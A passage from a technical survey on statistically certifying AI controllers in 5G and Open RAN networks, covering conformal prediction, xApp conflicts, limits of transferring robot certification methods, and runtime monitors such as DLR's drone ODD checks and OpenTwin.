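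For an app that makes predictions, the higher-level controller acts on the worst value in the interval. Suppose the 4G cell's load must stay below 65%. The prediction of 60% would allow the controller to switch off the 5G cell, but the upper end of the interval is 69%, so the controller leaves the 5G cell on. If the intervals miss the true load at most 20% of the time, the controller will switch off a cell and overload its neighbour at most that often.

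That 20% is a share of all decisions, including those to leave the cell on. If the controller switches cells off in 25% of its decisions, up to four in five of those switch-offs could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) limits the chance of acting and being wrong separately for each type of decision, which at least keeps good results on a common, easy type from masking errors on a rare one. An operator who wants to limit the share of switch-offs that are wrong should calibrate on switch-offs alone.

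Simeone and colleagues apply the method to a device that borrows a licensed frequency and must limit its average interference with the licence holder. The device doesn't know how strongly its signal will reach the licensed receiver, so it chooses its power for the worst case in the interval. With a single wide interval, the device had to transmit very weakly. The researchers then used the same AI model to generate several possible futures and built a narrower interval around each. This left out the unlikely values between the intervals, so the device could transmit at higher power under the same guarantee.

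For other apps, the higher-level controller looks for safe settings with a procedure called learn-then-test, which treats every candidate setting as unreliable until the test data provide strong enough evidence that it is reliable. The more settings it tests, the stricter the standard each has to meet. If a 5% chance of error is split equally among 100 settings, the zero-failure rule requires 757 runs per setting instead of 299.

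An adaptive version drops weak candidates early and spends the remaining runs on better ones. It measures the evidence with bets, as Dejavu does. Simeone and colleagues compared the two versions on a scheduler with adjustable fairness and transmission power. The average latency of high-priority users had to stay within a limit, with at most a 10% chance of approving a setting that exceeded it. With the same amount of data, the adaptive version found settings that served the other users more efficiently. The original version couldn't certify any latency limit below 7 milliseconds.

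In both approaches, the operating range is the set of conditions that produced the calibration data, and the guarantee holds on average over those conditions. Simeone and colleagues note that testing may involve large simulations, field trials or both, but they report no trial in a live network. If all the runs are simulated, the guarantee holds only in the simulator.

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) uses conformal intervals to handle conflicts between xApps in a closed-loop simulation. The intervals are calibrated on 180 errors from a simple predictor of signal strength. Raising their coverage from 80% to 99% nearly doubled their width but changed KPI violations, throughput and energy use by only a few percent. Under the standard rule, however, the 99% width is set by the largest of the 180 errors. The predictor also ignores changes in signal blockage and serving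 cell. The paper acknowledges that the intervals' coverage may be worse in a real deployment.

New traffic patterns, or another app that affects the same KPI, can invalidate the calibration. Simeone and colleagues therefore add a method that continues to adjust the intervals during operation. This keeps the long-run average error near its target, but the method can respond only after errors have occurred.

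### Calibrating for each context

If one evening in five is a match night, intervals with 80% coverage can be wrong on every match night. An operator could calibrate on match nights alone, but a new stadium has no data from past matches.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, adapt data from other contexts instead. A context describes current conditions, such as the type of area and how fast users are moving. They start from weighted conformal prediction, which uses importance weighting to give more influence to past occasions that resemble the new context.

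In the earlier example, suppose the errors of 8, 9 and 12 points came from crowded periods, and such periods count three times as much in the new context. The other six errors each have a weight of 1. The new occasion is also crowded, so its weight is 3. The method places it last because its error is unknown. The total weight is 18, and 80% of that is 14.4. Adding the weights from the smallest error upward gives 12 at the 9-point error and 15 at the 12-point error, which is the first total to reach 14.4. The interval therefore extends 12 points either side of the prediction, from 48% to 72%.

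Calculating the weights normally requires data from the new context. Yoo and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network on many pairs of known contexts to tell which context in a pair a measurement came from. If a measurement is three times as likely to come from one context as from the other, its weight is 3. Once trained, the network can estimate weights for a new context from its description alone.

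The weighted method was tested on a real 5G dataset, using an xApp that sorts traffic into four types with 82.2% accuracy. The calibration data came from users driving in mixed areas, and the test data from stationary users in residential areas. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target, while the weighted method met it. At 90% coverage, the weighted method's prediction sets contained 1.26 traffic types on average, compared with 1.54 for a simpler method that makes every set more cautious according to how much the contexts differ.

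A simulated test estimated a scheduler's average latency from predictions of which of 32 users the scheduler would serve next. The ordinary method always underestimated the latency. The weighted method's range included the true value when the target coverage was 90% or higher.

This partly solves the averaging problem, because the guarantee applies to a named context. The guarantee is still an average within that context, and "stationary users in residential areas" covers many streets and hours. The guaranteed coverage also falls by half the average error in the estimated weights. Calculating that error requires data from the new context, so a certificate would need at least a small sample from it. A certificate would also usually need coverage above 90%, and at those levels the number of traffic types in each answer varied widely.

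The method assumes that contexts differ only in how often each measurement occurs, and that a given measurement means the same thing in every context. This can hold when the network is busier in the evening, but it fails when a software update makes the scheduler respond differently to the same measurements. No reweighting of the old data can correct for that change.

### Estimating what another action would have done

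Before replacing an app, an operator may want to know what would have happened if the network had acted differently. Recorded data can give the wrong answer when the old controller used information missing from the records, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding.

Suppose a base station accepts users from a neighbour mainly when it is quiet, but the records don't include its load. It is quiet half the time. Users who move to it get 50 Mbps when it is quiet and 10 Mbps when it is busy. If it accepts 90% of requests when quiet and 10% when busy, the recorded handovers average 46 Mbps, but handing over every user would average only 30 Mbps. The importance weights used in off-policy evaluation would not correct this error, because calculating them requires data on everything that influenced the old controller's choices.

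As with the HIV-testing vans, choosing actions at random removes the bias. It can also harm service, so operators will collect few such data. Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin (2026), in *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks*, combine a small random sample with a large number of ordinary records. A model trained on the ordinary records first predicts a rough range for the KPI. The method then calculates three possible amounts by which to widen it:

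1. The amount needed for 90% coverage, using only the random sample.
2. The amount needed for 90% coverage, using the random sample and the ordinary records together.
3. The amount needed for 87.5% coverage, using only the random sample.

The method's formula combines three intervals. Each extends the same rough range by some amount, so the formula always selects the middle amount. The final interval is therefore never narrower than the 87.5% interval from random data, and its coverage is at least 87.5% however misleading the ordinary records are.

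This guarantee is an average over network conditions and over possible random samples. It holds only if every action has some chance of being selected in the random sample and the mix of conditions is the same there as in later use. If an operator does not randomise handovers when cells are busy, the guarantee does not cover busy cells. The method also treats each decision separately, and Qchohi and colleagues leave interacting controllers to future work. This is a serious omission for cell switching, where a neighbour's decision can change the result.

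### Coverage and width in the handover and scheduling tests

Qchohi and colleagues tested the method in two simulators, with 7,000 ordinary records and 50 random decisions in each. In one test, a hidden load influenced handovers. In the other, the records left out how much radio capacity a scheduler had to share among eight users.

An earlier method used for comparison assumes that the records contain everything the controller used. As the hidden factor's influence grew, this method's coverage fell from about 91% to 78% for scheduling and 75% for handovers. Its intervals were fairly narrow, but only because they left out too many true values. The new method's average coverage stayed above 90% in these comparisons.

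Its intervals were also much narrower than those of another valid method, which has to split the small random sample in two. On average, they were about as wide as 87.5% intervals calculated from the random sample alone, so the thousands of ordinary calibration records did little to reduce the width. The reduction was small because fifty random decisions between two actions leave only about 25 for each. The 90% rule selects the 24th smallest error and the 87.5% rule selects the 23rd, so the ordinary records can only move the result between two neighbouring values.

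The ordinary records did make the results more consistent. Each test had 100 repetitions, and Qchohi and colleagues counted how often coverage fell below 87.5%:

| KPI predicted | New method | Random sample alone, at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining queues under the channel-aware scheduler | 23–30% of repetitions | 38–48% |
| Throughput without a handover | 7–13% | 18–40% |

Rates this high are consistent with the guarantee, because the guaranteed 87.5% is only an average over random samples. With 25 random decisions, theory predicts that the interval in the last column will fall short of 87.5% about 38% of the time. An operator has only one sample, though, and can't tell whether its interval falls short.

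Using the largest of the 25 errors would give at least 87.5% coverage with about 96% confidence, but would widen the intervals. An operator would need 299 independent random decisions for each action, drawn from the whole operating range, to reduce the allowed miss rate to 1% at 95% confidence.

After a change in traffic or equipment, the operator needs a new random sample. The old records can stay in the calculation because the lower limit on the width depends only on the random sample. If those records no longer describe the network, the intervals may be wider than necessary, but the 87.5% guarantee still holds.

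## Which results from robots fail to carry over to radio networks

Certification methods developed for robots rely on six assumptions about the real system, all of which are harder to satisfy in a live radio network. Researchers have documented some of the differences between robots and radio networks, and the others are inferences from how networks operate.

| Assumption | Robot | Live radio network | Basis for the difference |
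|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Engineers can return it to a starting state | Each period starts with the users and load that the last one left | Limitation stated by Tangri and Calliess; the details are inference |
| Stable dynamics | Wear changes it slowly | Traffic, users and software can change within days | Published descriptions |
| Separable systems | The controller usually affects one machine | Neighbouring cells and other xApps react to it | Tests on emulators and in simulation |
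| Action coverage | Engineers can vary the old controller's commands | A fixed rule never tries the alternatives | Published account of Wi-Fi networks |
| Known outcome | Sensors show whether it fell | Effects can appear late or in another cell | Published descriptions and inference |
| Requirement | A limit on physical failures | Often a limit on an averaged KPI | Inference, with one simulated example |

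### Trials and conditions that don't repeat

An engineer can put a quadrotor back at its starting point with a fresh battery between test flights, but an operator can't return a radio network to an earlier state. The load at 8.15 depends on what the controller did at 8.00, so a month of records from one cell is closer to one long run than to thousands of short ones.

In cell switching, morning traffic normally brings every cell back on. This partly substitutes for a reset, so an engineer could treat each night as one run. But a school holiday or a faulty neighbouring cell can affect several nights in a row, and it would be wrong to count those nights as independent evidence under the zero-failure rule.

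Conditions in a radio network also change faster than a robot's motors wear out. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) attributes the drift of traffic away from a model's training data to changes in movement, demand and infrastructure, and to events that attract crowds. The drift may affect only a few cells while the overall network looks stable. Lu and colleagues add that independently developed apps acting on the same resources make the environment change over time. A certificate for one xApp could therefore become invalid because another vendor updated a different xApp.

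Radio networks differ from robots only in degree here, since a quadruped may also walk from a laboratory floor onto grass. But its engineers can usually see that the surface has changed.

### Conflicts between xApps

According to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), Open RAN specifications require developers to train and validate each model offline before publishing it, but validated xApps can still conflict when they run together. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) similarly concludes from building xApps that conflict management is unnecessary for one app but becomes necessary as soon as a second is added.

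The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, recognises three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two apps control the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they control different settings that affect each other or the same KPI, and engineers can observe the connection. An implicit conflict is similar, except that engineers can't observe the connection.

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured a direct conflict between two xApps on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radio hardware through simulated surroundings. One xApp tried to maximise throughput and the other to save energy, and both set how many of a base station's 50 frequency blocks went to one group of users. Alone, the throughput xApp achieved a median of about 4 Mbps, and the energy xApp kept its allocation to about 5 blocks. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput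 was about 50% lower than with the throughput xApp alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy xApp alone.

The paper's abstract gives a maximum loss of 30% for conflicting goals, which doesn't match that 50% unless the abstract uses a different measure. It also reports a 16% throughput loss between xApps with similar goals.

These two xApps were simple test programs that drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds. They didn't respond to the network or to each other, so the loss came entirely from each one overwriting the other's commands. The experiment is good evidence that testing two xApps separately can miss a serious problem. But it doesn't measure how neighbouring cells react, because the emulated network had only one base station, with six phones within 50 metres of it.

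### Predicting a conflict from separate tests

Separate tests can sometimes predict how two xApps will behave together. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, start from the fact that the latest command to a shared setting takes effect. If app *i* sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its share of control is roughly

share of app *i* = (1/τᵢ) / (sum of 1/τ over all the apps)

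If an energy xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp acts every 10 seconds, the energy xApp would control the setting five-sixths of the time. The predicted distribution of each KPI is the average of the distributions from the separate tests, weighted by each xApp's share of the time.

They checked the predictions on Colosseum with three phones and three combinations of timing. For each combination, they compared the predicted and measured probabilities that throughput would be below any given level. The largest difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 across the combinations. The separate distributions for the two xApps differed by 0.34, so the method removed at least half of a fairly small disagreement.

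That accuracy may be enough to choose which apps to run together, but it is far too low for a certificate. If the method predicts that throughput will fall below a limit 1% of the time, an error of 0.08 means the true figure could be 9%. Timing also matters, because if both xApps act once a second, one just after the other, the first one's commands last only a moment, and neither app's own certificate would show this.

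The method also assumes that each app's decisions have little effect on the other's. Brach del Prever and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy may fall when the apps react strongly to each other. Cell-switching controllers react strongly to each other because each uses its neighbours' load as an input.

Single-cell certificates can all be true even when the controllers together push a cell past its load limit. Suppose a 4G cell has a load of 40% and must stay below 65%. Three 5G cells overlap it, and switching off any one of them would add 10 percentage points to its load. Each controller passes a test on its own because the load only reaches 50%. If all three controllers switch off their cells, the load reaches 70%.

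An operator could fix this by dividing the spare 25 points equally among the three controllers and certifying that each adds no more than 8.3 points. The certificates would then all hold at the same time, provided that the 4G cell's own load stays at or below 40%. However, none of the three could then switch off in this example, although two of them could have done so safely.

### Actions and outcomes missing from the records

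Off-policy evaluation can't assess actions the old controller never took, which is a problem for networks because their controllers often follow fixed rules. *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at Huawei, where the team trained a controller to choose channels for large Wi-Fi networks. Their historical records came from networks that changed settings once a day, and only to settings the existing algorithm chose. The new controller can change them every ten minutes.

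They ruled out exploring on live networks because bad settings would harm users, so they trained the controller in a simulator adjusted with real data. It has since run for months on live networks. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but there are still no real data on most of what a new controller will do until it runs.

Even when the records include an action, they may not show its effect. A quadrotor's sensors show within a fraction of a second whether a command moved it the right way. Lu and colleagues point out that network controllers work with delayed and aggregated measurements. After a 5G cell switches off, the effect appears in its neighbours' load, mixed with the effects of other apps' commands. How much of a KPI change each conflicting setting causes is still a research question in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*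 (2025).

Some failures may leave no record. A user whose phone loses its signal generates no throughput measurement, so the average throughput of connected users could rise. To avoid counting that rise as a success, an operator would have to record lost connections and failed attempts to connect across the whole area, including those that other cells observe.

### Good averages and badly served users

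A robot certificate usually puts an upper bound on how often a physical failure, such as a fall, occurs. Network KPIs are often averages, which can improve while some users lose service. If 99 users go from 40 to 42 Mbps and one drops from 40 to zero, average throughput rises by about 4%.

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* shows a similar contrast in a closed-loop simulation of 13 base stations and 117 devices. One xApp lowers transmission power to save energy, while another raises it when a user's signal is weak. The paper's method allows both commands if the predicted signal is safely above a limit, blocks or reduces the power cut if the signal is too weak, and briefly delays the cut if the prediction is uncertain.

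| Method | Throughput (Mbps) | Energy used (joules) | Decisions with the weakest signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict management | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always has priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Triage based on predicted signal | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Triage improved all three measures, but the weakest signal was still below its limit at more than half of the decisions. The method's statistical guarantee limits how often the signal falls too low after triage lets a pair of conflicting commands through. The guarantee held throughout the tests, where the signal never fell too low in those cases. But triage let through only 4.8% of the conflicting pairs, so the guarantee covered a small part of the service. The tests also had no run without the energy xApp, so they can't separate violations caused by the conflict from those caused by poor coverage.

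A robot's designers can usually agree that a crash is a failure, but a network operator has to decide how many users must be badly served, and for how long, before a night counts as a failure. Robot tests can also have badly chosen requirements. In the stunt-driving tests, the simulator's built-in score passed 76 trials that failed the test Chandra Shekar and colleagues designed, and rejected 115 that passed it. It rejected 73 of those 115 only because of collision flags raised while the simulator was resetting the scene.

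### Where networks have the advantage

Radio networks constantly collect measurements of their own operation. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), the standards for mobile networks already provide for checking a model's output in real time and retraining the model when its performance drops. But a retrained model is a new controller, so the old certificate would no longer cover it.

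Having many cells also helps engineers find the cause of a problem. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) describes a system that learns models of base station performance and looks for sudden drops in their accuracy. Engineers can tell a regional fault from a fault at one station by how many models are affected, a comparison they can't make in a laboratory with a single robot.

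Operators can also introduce a controller in a few cells first and quickly restore the old one. Switching a cell back on usually restores service, whereas a robot's crash cannot be undone. Operators can therefore reasonably test a new controller directly in situations where a robotics laboratory would refuse. But restoring the old controller does not recover an emergency call that has already failed, and *RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes the radio network as critical national infrastructure.

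### Many cells instead of resets

An operator with 3,000 cells could record 3,000 cell-nights in a single night, about ten times the 299 that the zero-failure rule requires for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. Such an operator might seem not to need resets.

The difficulty is that cells share causes of failure, such as a storm, a holiday or a software fault. If the results of any two cells on the same night have correlation r, then for estimating an average, n cells are worth only

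n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 70 cells are worth about 9, and even 3,000 are worth slightly less than 10.

Repeating the test on more nights helps, but engineers have to count areas and nights separately. Suppose a controller runs in 20 randomly chosen areas on 15 randomly chosen nights, and none of the 300 results is a failure. If it always fails in 1% of areas, there is an 82% chance that the test included none of them. With 95% confidence, engineers can conclude only that it always fails in fewer than 14% of areas. The same calculation for the 15 nights gives an upper limit of about 18% of nights on which it always fails. Testing more cells can therefore replace repeated trials as evidence about differences between places, but it can't replace testing on more nights.

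Cells can also affect each other's results. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) studied this effect on shared internet links in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*. A typical test gives a new algorithm to a small share of the traffic and compares it with the rest. In one of their laboratory tests, ten applications shared a link, and some used two connections instead of one. The link divides its capacity equally among connections, so if one application uses two, it gets 2/11 and the others get 1/11 each. Using two connections therefore appears to double throughput. If all ten applications use two, each gets a tenth of the capacity, the same as when they all use one.

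One of two widely used congestion control methods appeared to deliver 150% more throughput than the other when a few data flows used it, and 75% less when most did. Throughput was identical whether all the traffic used one or the other.

Those experiments didn't involve radio cells, but neighbouring cells share users and spare capacity in much the same way. A trial in one cell out of a hundred tests the new controller while the surrounding cells run as before. Spang and colleagues suggest two remedies. Engineers can roll out the new algorithm gradually, measure the traffic on both algorithms at each stage, and check whether the results change as more traffic uses the new one. They can also run a switchback test, which alternates all the traffic in one place between the old and new algorithms. In simulations based on Netflix data, both remedies substantially reduced the bias.

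A guarantee that holds on average doesn't require the cells to be alike. If an operator draws the test areas at random from all those the certificate will cover, the result applies to that whole group. A cautious roll-out usually doesn't choose areas at random, because it starts with quiet cells where little can go wrong.

The cells need to be alike when the operator wants to apply the result to a cell outside the group, or to one particular cell. They should at least have the same equipment and software, similar traffic and a similar arrangement of neighbours. Even that may not be enough. For example, the simplified twin that Campoy and colleagues tested was good enough for one cell but not for another in the same network. Traffic can also drift in only a few cells, so two cells that were alike during the test may differ a month later.

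### An energy-saving controller in Dejavu's test

Dejavu tests a new controller before it enters service, using recordings from the old one. Suppose an operator wants to use it to test a learned controller that would replace a simple rule, which switches a cell off whenever its load is below 10%. The learned controller makes 24 switching decisions between midnight and six. A night counts as a failure if any user in the area gets less than 5 Mbps for 15 minutes. The operator wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of nights fail.

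Training the candidate in a simulator and freezing it raise no new problems. The proof first fails when Dejavu reweights the recordings. At 15% load the rule always keeps the cell on, so the recordings don't show what would happen if a candidate switched it off.

The operator can repair this by making the rule partly random. Sometimes keeping a cell on when the rule would switch it off only uses more energy. Switching a cell off when the rule would keep it on is riskier, so the operator would allow it only when the neighbouring cells have plenty of spare capacity, and the certificate would cover the candidate's extra switch-offs only in those conditions. The randomised rule then becomes the incumbent, and Dejavu requires evidence that it is safe, such as 299 independent nights without a failure.

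The weights then limit how much the candidate can differ from the incumbent. A night's weight is the product of 24 ratios, one per decision, each dividing the candidate's probability of the chosen action by the incumbent's. Tangri and Calliess capped the weight at 2.72 for their simulated runner. The weight is sure to stay within that cap every night only if no ratio exceeds 2.72^(1/24), or about 1.04. If the incumbent switches off 10% of the time in some situation, the candidate can do so at most 10.4% of the time. Doubling the rate to 20% would take 17 successful promotions in a row.

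Dejavu's calculation of its bound also fails to carry over, because it needs independent runs. With one cell, it would take about 1,600 nights without a failure, or more than four years, and the network would have to stay the same throughout. Treating 70 cells as 70 runs a night would reduce this to 23 nights, but cells that share a night aren't independent. Averaging their results into one score per night makes the proof valid again if the nights are independent, but it saves no time because Dejavu limits its stakes. Its capital grows by only about 0.18% after a perfect night, whether the score comes from one cell or 70.

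The last failure occurs when the operator promotes the candidate to every cell. The recordings were made while all the neighbouring cells followed the old rule, so they no longer describe a cell's surroundings once its neighbours follow the candidate. Dejavu could treat all 70 cells as one system, but their 1,680 decisions a night would limit each ratio to about 1.0006, so the candidate could barely differ from the old rule.

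A direct switchback trial avoids the problems with weights and neighbours. The operator divides the network into areas far enough apart that they share no neighbouring cells. On each test night, it draws an area at random and runs the candidate on every cell there, switching back automatically to the old rule if service gets worse. Each switch back has to count as a failure, or the candidate would get credit for problems that the old rule solved.

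If one new area were tested each night, the 299 independent trials needed for the 1% limit would take about ten months, and a major software update during that time would mean starting again. Testing 20 areas a night would take only 15 nights, but the certificate would have to exclude holidays, big matches and any other kind of night the trial missed.

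## Checking in operation that the range still holds

A certificate that excludes holidays and big matches protects users only if the operator can tell when such a night begins and hand control back to the old rule. A runtime monitor is software that checks a certificate's assumptions while the controller is in service. It can check the operating conditions, the simulator's predictions or the outcomes, but each check misses some problems.

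### Conditions, predictions and outcomes

A condition monitor compares measurements with the limits of the stated range. On the quadrotor, it would read the wind speed and battery voltage and raise an alarm when either crosses its limit, possibly before anything fails. It can't detect a change in a quantity that the range leaves out, or a failure inside the range.

A prediction monitor compares the simulator's predictions with what the real system does. It can detect propeller wear even if nobody listed it as a parameter, because the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted. But accurate predictions don't imply good performance, as the boat controller trained without the thruster limit showed. The comparison also covers only the actions the controller takes and the quantities the sensors measure.

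An outcome monitor counts failures of the certified property itself, whatever their cause. It can detect a problem only after failures have happened and someone has observed them. *Position Paper* (2025) gives two examples from radio networks. A phone that estimates its position with a learned model needs its true position from the network to check the estimate, and a base station that predicts the best beam needs measurements from the phone.

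### The German Aerospace Center's monitors

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of condition monitors at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi, and a neural network searched the drone's camera images for people on the landing pad.

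The network's operational design domain covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set of permitted areas. One monitor checks these limits, with a separate sub-monitor for each. For height, the software subtracts the ground elevation on a map from the aircraft's satellite-navigation altitude. A second monitor checks the brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image. A safety switch marks the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks pass.

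The drone made twelve flights, eleven of them with mannequins on the ground. Several flights were deliberately outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 randomly chosen images out of the 6,993.

| Measure | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
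| Mannequins detected (recall) | 51% | 87% |

The limits matter, although the size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke them. Inside the operational design domain, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, and a condition monitor would not have raised an alarm for those misses.

On the last flight, three layers of clear tape on the lens blurred the images. The planned height, speed and camera angle were within their limits, and brightness, saturation and contrast were similar to those on other flights. Only the edge measure differed. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a monitor that lacked this measure would have missed the fault.

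Engineers can also generate the monitor automatically from the ODD, which avoids copying errors. Torens, Gupta and colleagues convert each limit into a rule that raises an alarm in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. They point out that an ODD can include conditions that are hard to sense, such as whether a surface is cobblestone or concrete. The monitor can't check such a limit, so it remains an assumption.

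### How phones and networks share the check

The drone carries all the sensors its monitors need, but in a mobile network the phone and the base station each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring. 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, addresses this in Release 19 of its specifications.

One use is beam prediction. A base station transmits in many narrow beams, and a phone can measure a few of them and use a learned model to predict which of the others would be best. A model trained on one arrangement of beams may fail on another, and the phone can't see how the base station has arranged them. The two therefore exchange information in six steps:

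1. The base station asks which AI functions the phone supports, and the phone lists them.
2. The base station sends the settings for a function. It can include an "associated ID", a label for the conditions on the network's side.
3. The phone checks the ID, its own conditions and whether it has a suitable model, then decides which functions are applicable.
4. The phone reports the result to the base station.
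5. If the function produces reports at regular intervals, the phone activates it automatically. Otherwise, the base station activates it.
6. If an active function stops being applicable, the phone reports the change but doesn't switch the function off. The base station should then do so.

In 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), "applicable" means only that the phone is ready to run the function. Checking the model's performance is a separate task. The network starts the check and decides how to respond, using either the phone's measurements or performance figures the phone calculates. In 2025, companies were still proposing that 3GPP define how long this monitoring may take.

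A matching ID means the phone can treat certain network conditions as the same as when its maker collected the training data. 3GPP discussions list two such conditions: how the measured beams correspond to the predicted ones, and whether the base station transmits its beams consistently. The ID is only a label, so a phone can't work out the beam directions or the antenna's height from it. A match also doesn't show which streets, user speeds or buildings the training data covered, or how accurate the model is. The phone has to check conditions on its own side, such as its speed. If the base station sends no ID, the phone's maker alone decides how to judge whether the model applies.

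The company Futurewei proposed to 3GPP that an ID be valid only within one cell. Under that rule, a match in one cell would be no evidence about another. Futurewei also noted that several models can share one ID, so the ID doesn't identify the model in use.

### Tests of generalisation

The 3GPP study that began in Release 18 lists generalisation among the measures for judging a model. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, describe its four tests, which use datasets A and B from different conditions:

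- Train on A and test on other data from A.
- Train on A and test on B.
- Train on A, continue training on B, and test on other data from B.
- Train on a mixture of A and B, and test on other data from B.

Gao and colleagues found that most research reports only the first test, which provides no evidence about new conditions. 3GPP supplies settings for generating the data but no standard dataset. It encourages companies to use simulation, so the results are subject to the sim-to-real gap.

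Gao and colleagues ran their own comparison on models that compress a phone's description of its radio channel so the base station can reconstruct it. The table shows their best model's reconstruction error in a new place, without further training there, as a share of the signal's power.

| Trained in | Tested in conference room | City streets | Factory | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | 0.03% | 13% | 27% | 11% |
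| City streets | 8% | 0.03% | 28% | 11% |
| Factory | 0.2% | 12% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Highway | 9% | 12% | 10% | 0.04% |

The conference-room and street data came from a ray-tracing simulator, and the factory and highway data from a statistical one. Gao and colleagues conclude that moving between simulators is especially harmful, but this model doesn't fit that pattern well. The factory version worked in the conference room, which came from a different simulator, while the conference-room version failed on the streets, which came from the same one. Transfer also depended on direction, since the factory version worked on the highway but the highway version failed in the factory. An operator can't tell from a scenario's name whether a model will work there.

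Further training on data from the new place cut the conference-room model's error to below 0.1% in all three other places. That training used the new place's full training set and as many passes as the original training, so the result doesn't show that a small sample would be enough.

### OpenTwin's prediction monitor

Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, built a digital twin that checks xApp commands before they reach the network. They had found that one open-source base station reported commands as successful without carrying them out, so an xApp can't rely on that reply. OpenTwin compares predictions with measurements instead:

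1. A learned model estimates the simulator settings that would reproduce the network's recent measurements. OpenTwin simulates several candidates and keeps the closest match.
2. With each new measurement, OpenTwin corrects the simulator's output for its recent errors, then calculates the error that remains.
3. A running total accumulates evidence of a change, as in Dejavu's betting test. When the total reaches a threshold, OpenTwin resynchronises by fitting the simulator again.
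4. Before an xApp acts, a fast formula predicts the KPIs that would follow, with an interval around them. OpenTwin allows the action only if the whole interval is within the operator's safety limits.
5. After the action, OpenTwin compares the measured KPIs with the prediction and adjusts the interval's width.

The correction in step 2 reduced the median error from 14–35% to 3–7%, depending on the size of the simulated network. But a twin can match closely and still have the wrong settings. As the uncorrected match improved in step 1, only about four of eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the others moved away. A twin with wrong settings could make poor predictions once the traffic changes.

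Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenTwin on a full 5G software stack with a simulated radio link. In eight of the twenty recordings, they changed the traffic partway through. The detector flagged five of these changes after one measurement (one second), and also caught an unplanned failure of the traffic source. It raised no alarm for the other three changes. One happened during a resynchronisation already under way, and in the other two the correction in step 2 kept the error small.

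Those two missed alarms matter for a certificate. The corrected twin still made good predictions, but engineers would have run any earlier simulated tests without that correction. An operator relying on those tests should also monitor the uncorrected error.

On the software stack, the intervals contained the true result 85% of the time, below the 90% target, but OpenTwin approved no unsafe actions, partly because its approvals were conservative. In separate simulated tests with an error budget of 30%, it allowed only 47% of the safe actions and achieved 40% of the possible energy saving. About 8% of the actions it allowed were unsafe. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, including refusals.

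The final tests used real radio equipment connected by cable and an adjustable device to weaken the signal. Throughput had to stay above 30 Mbps. OpenTwin approved reductions in signal strength of up to 30 dB and refused 35 and 40 dB. Without the check, throughput fell below the limit at 40 dB but stayed just above it at 35 dB. The tests show that the loop works on real hardware, but they did not include a live network with neighbouring cells and ordinary users.

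### Recalibrating with adaptive conformal inference

Step 5 uses adaptive conformal inference, which changes the width q of a conformal interval after every result so that it can follow changing conditions:

new q = q + γ × (miss − α), but never below zero

Here "miss" is 1 if the true result fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 10%, a miss widens the interval by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ. These adjustments balance when one result in ten is a miss.

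The method needs no assumption about how conditions change, but its guarantee takes time to become useful. If errors range from 0 to B, then after T decisions

average miss rate ≤ α + (B + γ)/(γT)

With B = 50 percentage points and γ = 0.5, the last term is 101/T. It falls to 1 percentage point after 10,100 decisions, or 105 days at one decision every 15 minutes. OpenTwin's simulated tests of changing traffic lasted only 27 to 35 decisions. In that time, the width could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points but needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6, and coverage fell to about 85%.

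The average can also hide errors in the decisions that matter most. OpenTwin uses one interval width for all actions, including leaving the network unchanged. If it rejects most requests to switch off cells, most results will come from leaving the network unchanged, which is easier to predict. Those results narrow the interval, which may then be too narrow for the next switch-off.

### How long it takes to detect more failures

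Suppose a controller certified to fail in at most 1% of runs starts failing in 3%. An outcome monitor can keep a running total that starts at 1, like Dejavu's capital. Each failure multiplies the total by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the runs are independent, raising the alarm when the total reaches 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

At a 3% failure rate, the logarithm of the total grows per run by an average of

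0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.01316

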